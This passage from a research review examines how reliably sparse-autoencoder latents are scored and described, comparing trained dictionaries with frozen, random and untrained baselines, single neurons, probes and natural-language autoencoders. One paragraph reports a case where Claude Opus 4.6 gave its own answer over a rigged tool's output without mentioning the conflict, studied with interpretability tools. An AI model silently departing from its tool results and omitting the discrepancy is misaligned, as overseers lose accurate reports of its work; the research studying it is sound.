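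Chen wrote a rule that answers "no" if a passage has the number of marks used in silent passages, and "yes" otherwise. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on activating and silent passages, was 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had originally scored the descriptions. The rule had an advantage because Chen supplied the number of marks used in silent passages. A version without that information scored 0.902 on 500 new latents, where the language models scored 0.844. On a small set of runs for Gemma 2 2B, comparing this version with the language models was inconclusive.

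Chen does not conclude that the language models were counting marks. Neither of the two models tested was less likely to accept an activating passage when it had the same number of marks as the silent passages. When Chen rebuilt the tests so that both kinds of passage had similar marks, the counting rule's score fell to chance, but Llama 3.1 70B's score hardly changed.

The study also does not show that published rankings are wrong. Repairing the marks changed the gap between two Gemma dictionaries, published as 0.03, by only 0.004. Another test, on 49 latents, did not show that the way Neuronpedia cuts its passages changes how latents rank. That result is only weakly reassuring, because the test missed an artificial cue that Chen had planted as a check.

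The safest conclusion is that the level of a score means little on its own. Chen proposes counting a score as evidence about a description only if it beats every rule that ignores the description and a shuffled description doesn't do equally well. Some scorers can meet this standard. On web text cut at random positions, the predictions of a commercial model called Jev had an average correlation with the actual activations of 0.331 when it was given the right descriptions and 0.013 when it was given shuffled ones.

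### Pairs that look clear on their own

Scoring latents one at a time can't show how a latent relates to its neighbours. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a visual tool for checking descriptions and tried it with three interpretability researchers on a Gemma 2 9B dictionary with 16,384 latents. One latent fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", and another fired only on "state". Each had a reasonable description, but comparing them showed that the first latent covered "sta" words except "state", which looks like absorption.

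Kim and colleagues call such cases incoherent splitting. In a more extreme form, two latents could each fire on an arbitrary selection of mathematical terms. Both would look like mathematics latents, and nobody could say what distinguishes them. A detection test could expose these pairs if the passages where a latent doesn't fire were chosen from those where its closest neighbours do. The description "words beginning with sta" would then fail on passages about states.

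Such pairs seem to be rare. The researchers' sessions yielded between 18 and 57 latents of this kind after a classifier extended their judgements to the whole dictionary. The search covered only pairs with fairly similar decoder directions, so it could have missed others.

Latents with no coherent theme were a much bigger problem. Kim and colleagues compared the researchers' labels with labels assigned by fixed thresholds, including one on the average interpretability score. The thresholds correctly identified only 10% of the incoherent latents and classed 58% as well explained. The researchers correctly identified 67% to 87%.

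The 58% figure partly reflects a lenient threshold, since a latent could pass with an average score of 0.35, when chance is 0.5. The reference labels are also uncertain. One of the paper's authors, with help from a language model, labeled 233 latents that the researchers had often inspected because they were hard to classify.

### Scoring without a written description

Every score so far depends on both the latent and its description, so a low score could reflect a problem with either. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) score latents without descriptions. They show an evaluator five passages, four that activate the latent at a similar strength and one intruder that doesn't activate it, and ask which is the intruder. Random guessing is right 20% of the time. The method also suits latents that people can recognise but can't easily describe.

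They tested 56 latents from top-k autoencoders with $k = 32$, trained on the small language model SmolLM2. They served as the human evaluators themselves and found the intruder 65% of the time, or 78% when the passages came from the strongest tenth of activations. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.84. People usually did better than Claude, so Claude was not relying on patterns too obscure for people to see.

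A variant of the test checks whether a latent's meaning changes with how strongly it activates. All five passages activate the latent, but one activates it at a different strength from the rest. If the latent detects a single concept that is either present or absent, the odd one out should be impossible to find. Llama 3.1 70B picked out a weakly activating passage from among four of the strongest 51% of the time, but it did no better than chance when most of the passages activated the latent weakly. Weak and strong activations of the same latent therefore often look different.

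Paulo and Belrose also tried a method that needs less compute, using a small embedding model to check whether passages that activate a latent resemble one another more than they resemble non-activating passages. Its correlation with human scores was only 0.48, probably because the model compares whole passages and gives little weight to the tokens that activate the latent.

Leaving out the description doesn't solve the other problems. If the intruder has nothing to do with "stop", an evaluator can find it without noticing that the other four passages all say "don't stop" or "can't stop". The test also doesn't reveal gaps, because it again uses only passages on which the latent fired. Marks could reveal the intruder here too, since its marks fall on random tokens. In the Neuronpedia data, a rule that accepted a passage whenever its marks formed one unbroken span was right 92% of the time.

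The share of latents that pass also depends on the chosen standard. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies intruder detection to a model that predicts protein structures, and counts a latent as interpretable if its score is at least 0.5. A weaker standard in its released code, which requires only that the score be statistically significantly better than chance, would pass 61 of the 141 latents. Passing the weaker standard shows that a latent's examples have something in common, but not that a person could say what the latent detects.

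### What a score report should state

van der Ben and colleagues ask researchers to name the test text and the explainer, explain how they chose examples, give the number of draws and include a measure of stability. They suggest caution if the intraclass correlation is below 0.5, or if the top-ranked latents overlap between draws less than twice as much as chance predicts. Chen would add the best score achieved by a rule that ignores the description. Chen also recommends cutting passages at random positions and marking silent passages in the same way as activating ones. For simulation, a report should say how much of the correlation comes from picking out tokens within a passage, since some of it may come only from recognising which passages are active.

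These lists mainly help readers compare scores. To support a claim about what a latent detects, a report should also give the share of activating passages accepted and the share of silent passages wrongly accepted, with separate figures for random passages and near misses. Some near misses should come from the latent's closest neighbours. The report should state the latent's sensitivity to new examples and which latents the researchers excluded. It should give a random dictionary's score on the same test, because in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* a random dictionary scored 0.87 and a trained one 0.90.

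Repeating the tests can be inexpensive. At the prices Paulo and colleagues reported for Llama, detection scoring on five draws would cost about $3,000 for 100,000 latents, or $30 for a random sample of 1,000. A sample is enough to compare the average scores of two dictionaries. Anyone who plans to rely on a particular latent, for example to monitor a model for deception, needs to test it on near misses and for sensitivity.

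## Comparisons with random dictionaries, untrained models and single neurons

High interpretability scores seem to support the following argument:

1. The latents in a dictionary have clear descriptions that predict when they fire.
2. Only a dictionary that had found the network's features would have such latents.
3. So this dictionary has found the network's features.

Unreliable scores weaken the first premise. The second premise fails if clear descriptions also turn up in dictionaries with random parts, untrained networks or single neurons.

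Early comparisons seemed to support the second premise. The post *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* reported higher interpretability scores for sparse-coding latents than for several kinds of baseline direction. Paulo and colleagues later tested a random top-k autoencoder, which scored close to chance. But autoencoders that are random in one part and trained in the rest score much better.

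### Frozen dictionaries

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested three hybrids in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*:

- A frozen decoder keeps its random decoder directions throughout training, while the encoder learns.
- A frozen encoder keeps its random encoder directions, while the activation threshold and the decoder learn.
- A softly frozen decoder can change its directions, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. After every training step, the method moves any direction that has strayed too far back to this limit.

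For their main comparison they trained BatchTopK dictionaries on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Each had 73,728 latents, an L0 of 160 and 500 million tokens of training data. They then scored 200 random latents from each dictionary by detection, using 50 activating passages and 50 random silent ones per latent. The trained dictionary averaged 0.90 and the softly frozen one 0.88. (The paper's abstract gives 0.87 for the baselines.)

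The next table gives the other results, averaged over three training runs. Probing is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the single best latent for a concept (chance is 0.5). Editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a city or person without altering other facts.

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
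| Softly frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues say that the baselines match trained dictionaries, scoring 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. But the baseline probing score comes from the dictionary with a frozen decoder, which does badly at editing, and the baseline editing score comes from the one with a softly frozen decoder, which does badly at probing. Across two designs and three layers, trained dictionaries were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing, 20 of 30 on editing and all 30 on explained variance. Training therefore helps, but much less than one would expect if these tests measured whether a dictionary had found the right features.

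The editing score averages how often the targeted fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that does nothing scores 0.5, the average of 0 and 1. One frozen JumpReLU dictionary for Llama 3 8B failed to train, with an explained variance of 0 and probing at chance, and it still scored 0.485 for editing. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is therefore only slightly better than doing nothing. At layer 19 of Gemma, the trained BatchTopK dictionary scored only 0.51, so the small gap there between trained and frozen dictionaries is weak evidence about either.

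An appendix repeats the test for plain top-k on layer 12, also with an L0 of 160, and again reports that the frozen versions are competitive.

### How much a softly frozen decoder can learn

The softly frozen decoder is the closest match in interpretability, though its dictionary may not be entirely random. Korznikov and colleagues argue that this dictionary has almost no chance of representing the network's features. They calculate a probability below $10^{-315}$ that a given feature direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with any of the 73,728 random starting directions.

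The calculation is right, but it concerns whether a decoder direction can come very close to a feature. A latent can learn a great deal without doing so. Let $r$ be its random starting direction and $u$ any direction perpendicular to $r$, both of length one. Then

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

also has length one and satisfies the limit exactly. Training can choose $u$ freely. If $u$ is a feature direction, the latent has a cosine of 0.6 with that feature, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

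The leftover random part does less harm than it seems to, because several latents can share a feature. Suppose $m$ latents all take the feature as their $u$, and their random parts are perpendicular to one another. When the feature is present with strength 1, the best equal activations leave a squared error of

$$\frac{0.64}{0.64 + 0.36\,m}.$$

That falls from 0.64 for one latent to 0.26 for five and 0.15 for ten, because the feature parts add up while the random parts point in different directions. A dictionary with 160 active latents per token can combine latents this way to some extent.

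Detection scores depend only on when a latent fires. The encoder determines this and is unrestricted, so a softly frozen latent could learn to detect a feature perfectly but reconstruct it poorly.

Raising the minimum cosine to 0.95 shrinks the free part of each direction from 0.6 to 0.31, but the editing score falls only from 0.73 to 0.68 and explained variance from 0.79 to 0.69. When the decoder directions are drawn in the same way but fully frozen, the editing score drops to 0.56 and explained variance to 0.43. A little freedom to move therefore recovers most of the loss from freezing, which suggests that the softly frozen dictionary learns something substantial about the network.

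Probing scores, by contrast, are similar with a minimum cosine of 0.8 (0.66), a minimum of 0.95 (0.64) and a fully frozen decoder (0.67). This makes sense because a probe uses only the latents' activations, which come from the encoder. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that in a dictionary with tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

The frozen encoder is the hardest test for interpretability, since it fixes in advance which direction each latent responds to. About 30% of its latents still had detection scores above 0.7. This is direct evidence against the second premise, because training did not steer those latents towards a concept. Overall, though, its scores fall well short of an average of 0.90, so the near-tie depends on letting the encoder learn.

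The early training of an ordinary JumpReLU dictionary gives another reason to take the softly frozen dictionary seriously. Explained variance had reached 0.80 after 5% of training, compared with 0.86 at the end, while most decoder directions were still close to their random starting points. Good reconstruction early in training is therefore weak evidence that training has found meaningful directions. This result doesn't show how far the directions move later.

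### Planted features

The true features in real activation vectors are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues also tested dictionaries on artificial vectors. Each vector had 100 entries and was the sum of about 20 features from a set of 3,200 with random directions. They trained dictionaries with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, which matched the total number of features and the approximate number in each vector. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent's decoder direction was close to it. For BatchTopK, for example, the cosine between the two directions had to be above 0.8.

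| Design | Recovered, all features equally common | Recovered, frequencies vary |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Almost none | 7% to 9% |

When all 3,200 features were equally common, the three weaker designs had an explained variance of about 0.67, although BatchTopK recovered only 3 features. When frequencies varied, all four designs had an explained variance of 0.71. Someone choosing by reconstruction could not have known that one design had found about five times as many features as the others.

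Korznikov and colleagues attribute the success of top-k to its hard limit on the number of active features for each input, which makes training less likely to find some other sparse description. This explanation is plausible but untested.

In the second version of the experiment, the rarest features occurred in about one in 316,000 inputs and the most common in 6%. The dictionaries found almost only the common ones, as the atomic theory of Peng and colleagues would predict. The recovery percentages therefore make the dictionaries look worse than they are. If the dictionaries recovered features strictly in order of frequency, finding 43% of them would cover about 99% of all feature occurrences, and finding 8% would cover about 55%. The top-k dictionary would serve a user who cares about ordinary text fairly well, but not someone looking for a rare and dangerous behaviour.

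The test also packs an unusually large number of features into few dimensions. Garg and colleagues' result implies that a clean linear readout of 20 active features out of 3,200 needs on the order of $20^2 \times \ln 3200$ dimensions, or roughly 3,200, while these vectors have 100. A failure here does not imply a failure in a network that has more dimensions for its features.

The artificial features occur independently, whereas real features are surely correlated. Korznikov and colleagues argue that correlations would only make recovery harder. They also tested the four designs on *SynthSAEBench* data, where features are correlated, and measured the average cosine similarity between each true feature and its closest latent. With $k = 100$, top-k scored 0.83, JumpReLU 0.50, BatchTopK 0.49 and Matryoshka 0.38.

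That ranking seems to conflict with the original *SynthSAEBench* study, in which Matryoshka recovered the features best. The two groups trained their dictionaries differently, so training may matter as much as design. I would not conclude from either result that one selection rule finds true features and another doesn't.

### Dictionaries for untrained networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a dictionary trained on it cannot contain learned features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained top-k dictionaries with $k = 32$ on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

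- the ordinary trained model
- the model as it was before training began
- a model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings left in place
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding

For each dictionary, Llama 3.1 70B described 100 randomly chosen latents and was then given the fuzzing test. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored noticeably lower than the trained ones. Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear difference in their one-layer model, so the difference between trained and randomised networks seems to shrink as the networks get larger.

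A transformer with random weights still gives each token a consistent embedding and passes it up through the layers, so a latent can fire on one particular word, which makes it very easy to describe. In the control, the same word gets a different vector each time and the descriptions stop working, which suggests that the clear descriptions come from the consistent embeddings.

Heap and colleagues illustrate this with a calculation. If the input is a sparse combination of directions, $x = Dz$, then multiplying it by any weight matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$. This changes the directions but not the sparse strengths $z$, so a dictionary can still find them. In their toy experiments, a small random network also made unstructured inputs look sparser than they were, but they leave open which of the two effects matters more in random transformers.

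Heap and colleagues found one measure that did separate trained from untrained networks, the entropy of a latent's activation over different tokens. A latent that fires only on "Paris" has an entropy of 0, while one that spreads its activation evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models, average entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the randomised models, it was generally lower and did not rise. However, the control had the highest entropy, so high entropy does not prove abstraction.

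The descriptions can still be accurate despite these results. A latent described as "the word Paris" may detect exactly that word, in a trained or an untrained network. An accurate description therefore doesn't show that the network learned the concept. This problem is most serious for latents that respond to single tokens, and Heap and colleagues explicitly do not claim that dictionaries for trained models contain nothing beyond such latents.

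### Describing neurons as they stand

People turned to dictionaries partly because single neurons seemed unreadable. Researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire now argue that neurons can be described just as well as dictionary features. If they are right, a clear description of a feature no longer suggests that the dictionary has uncovered something hidden.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata disputes the original evidence for superposition, some of which he helped find. The vision model InceptionV1 has a well-known circuit in which a car feature appears to spread into dog neurons. If the network were storing the car feature there, a later neuron would read that combination back out, but he now thinks none does. He also retrained the model with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the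 original model's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99% to 100% in the retrained model.

For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative end of a neuron's range) have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He explains that many poles that seem to mix different jobs grew from a single one. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

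The 90% figure comes from a preliminary audit and depends heavily on what counts as one concept. Cammarata acknowledges that it varies with how many weak activations one includes. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and a stricter judge might call that three concepts.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, published more systematic tests in November. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that uses only some of its MLP neurons on each token. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%, so most of a neuron's influence comes from its extremes. They then had AI agents run experiments on individual neurons and write descriptions, which they tested in three ways:

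- A judge used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model simulated the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting these back into the network repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.
- A model wrote texts that made the neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

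The first result is limited because it uses random text, which is an easier comparison than near misses. The second is more informative because it tests whether the description captures what the rest of the network depends on. Tigges and colleagues also use random directions as a baseline in their study of neurons' circuits, which is the same kind of control as a frozen dictionary.

The Goodfire agents' descriptions of neurons scored much higher than those Paulo and colleagues tested on Llama neurons, which scored barely above chance. The models differed, but the Goodfire agents also put more effort into each description. They could run experiments, while Paulo and colleagues wrote each description from one set of examples. The agents also concentrated on strong activations and treated the two ends of a neuron's range separately. Latents may therefore have outperformed neurons in 2024 partly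 because the method of description suited latents better.

The neuron results show that clear descriptions don't have to come from a dictionary, but they don't make dictionaries redundant. The results concern MLP neurons, whereas most dictionaries describe the residual stream, which has no neurons. Neurons and latents could also both be useful units, just as words and topics are both useful for describing a text.

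### Latents against ordinary classifiers

Another way to test whether latents match real concepts is to train classifiers on them. If a dictionary contains a latent for a concept, a classifier trained on latents should need fewer examples and be less affected by bad data than one trained on the raw activation vector.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoders on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page. They used JumpReLU dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main tests with top-k dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a simple classifier on them. They compared this approach with five standard methods applied to the raw vectors, including logistic regression and a small neural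 network.

They imitated a practitioner who tries every available method and keeps whichever does best on validation data. Adding classifiers based on latents to the options changed the choice on 14 of the 113 tasks when data was plentiful, and slightly lowered average performance on the test data. It brought no average gain when examples were scarce or when one class was rare. Latents also did no better than logistic regression in a direct comparison on wrongly labelled data.

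Latents often did worse when the test data differed from the training data. One latent, described as "mentions of living rooms", separated English sentences that mentioned living rooms from those that did not almost perfectly (AUC 0.99). When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the latent did not fire on the French phrase at all. It detected something closer to an English expression than to the concept in its description. Another latent identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, although its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

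The most interesting result in favour of dictionaries involved a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. The activations of a latent that fires on ungrammatical text often conflicted with the labels, and 25% of the labels were wrong according to a majority vote of three language models. On the mislabelled sentences, the latent was right far more often than logistic regression. Its overall accuracy was about the same, however, so it must have done worse on the correctly labelled sentences. Logistic regression on the raw vectors could also find the labelling errors once the researchers thought to look for them.

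Weak baselines can make a method look better than it is. When Kantamneni and colleagues let the latent-based classifier use every token in a text but limited the baselines to the last token, it won on 19.6% of 60 tasks, up from 2.2%. Its share fell to 8.7% when they gave the baselines a good way to use every token too.

This result is limited evidence against dictionaries, because if features are directions, logistic regression can find the relevant direction from labelled examples without a dictionary. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that even a dictionary of the true features might give only a small advantage. The study shows that classification doesn't provide the missing evidence for the second premise, and that dictionaries are more likely to be useful mainly for finding concepts that nobody has labelled.

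### Descriptions without a dictionary

Dictionaries now have a competitor for that use as well. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) replaces the list of latents with ordinary text. One copy of a language model turns an activation vector into a written description, and a second copy turns the description back into a vector. Anthropic first teaches both copies to work with summaries of the text, then trains them together to make the reconstructed vector match the original. After training, the reconstructions explain 60% to 80% of the variance.

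With this method too, low reconstruction error does not guarantee that the text is accurate, and the descriptions often contain false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a specific source that the passage never mentions. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more often true.

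Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use dictionaries to check such descriptions. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 had to report the output of a tool rigged to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The written descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand, and dictionary latents supported this. A latent for numbers ending in 91 was already active on the original problem and influenced the answer more than a latent for the tool's result did. A latent can be useful in this way without being the network's basic unit, as long as its activity and effects fit the explanation.

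Others also continue to develop dictionaries. Anthropic's June 2026 *Circuits Updates* calls them "a valuable tool" and introduces a version that averages over whole turns of a conversation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) is more cautious, saying that such tools have taught researchers a great deal but "don't speak for themselves".

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, argue for trusting dictionaries in a narrower sense. They put a dictionary's reconstructions into a language model and use the results to derive an upper limit on the original model's loss. For GPT-2 small, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B, this limit was lower than the loss from guessing uniformly among all tokens, which they take as a sign that the dictionary preserves enough of the model's predictive behaviour. Uniform guessing is a very weak baseline, and a softly frozen dictionary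 might well pass the same test. They deliberately don't address whether individual latents are meaningful.

Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three frozen versions alongside any new design and comparing them on each measure separately. They don't think their results rule out dictionaries. They also considered the objection that testing latents one at a time is unfair because a concept may be spread over a group of them. With the five best latents per concept, the trained BatchTopK dictionary for layer 12 reached a probing accuracy of 0.85, compared with 0.80 for the best frozen one. The gap is wider than with a single latent, which gives the objection some support, but a dictionary whose latents are meaningful only in groups would be much harder to use for naming, monitoring or editing one concept at a time.
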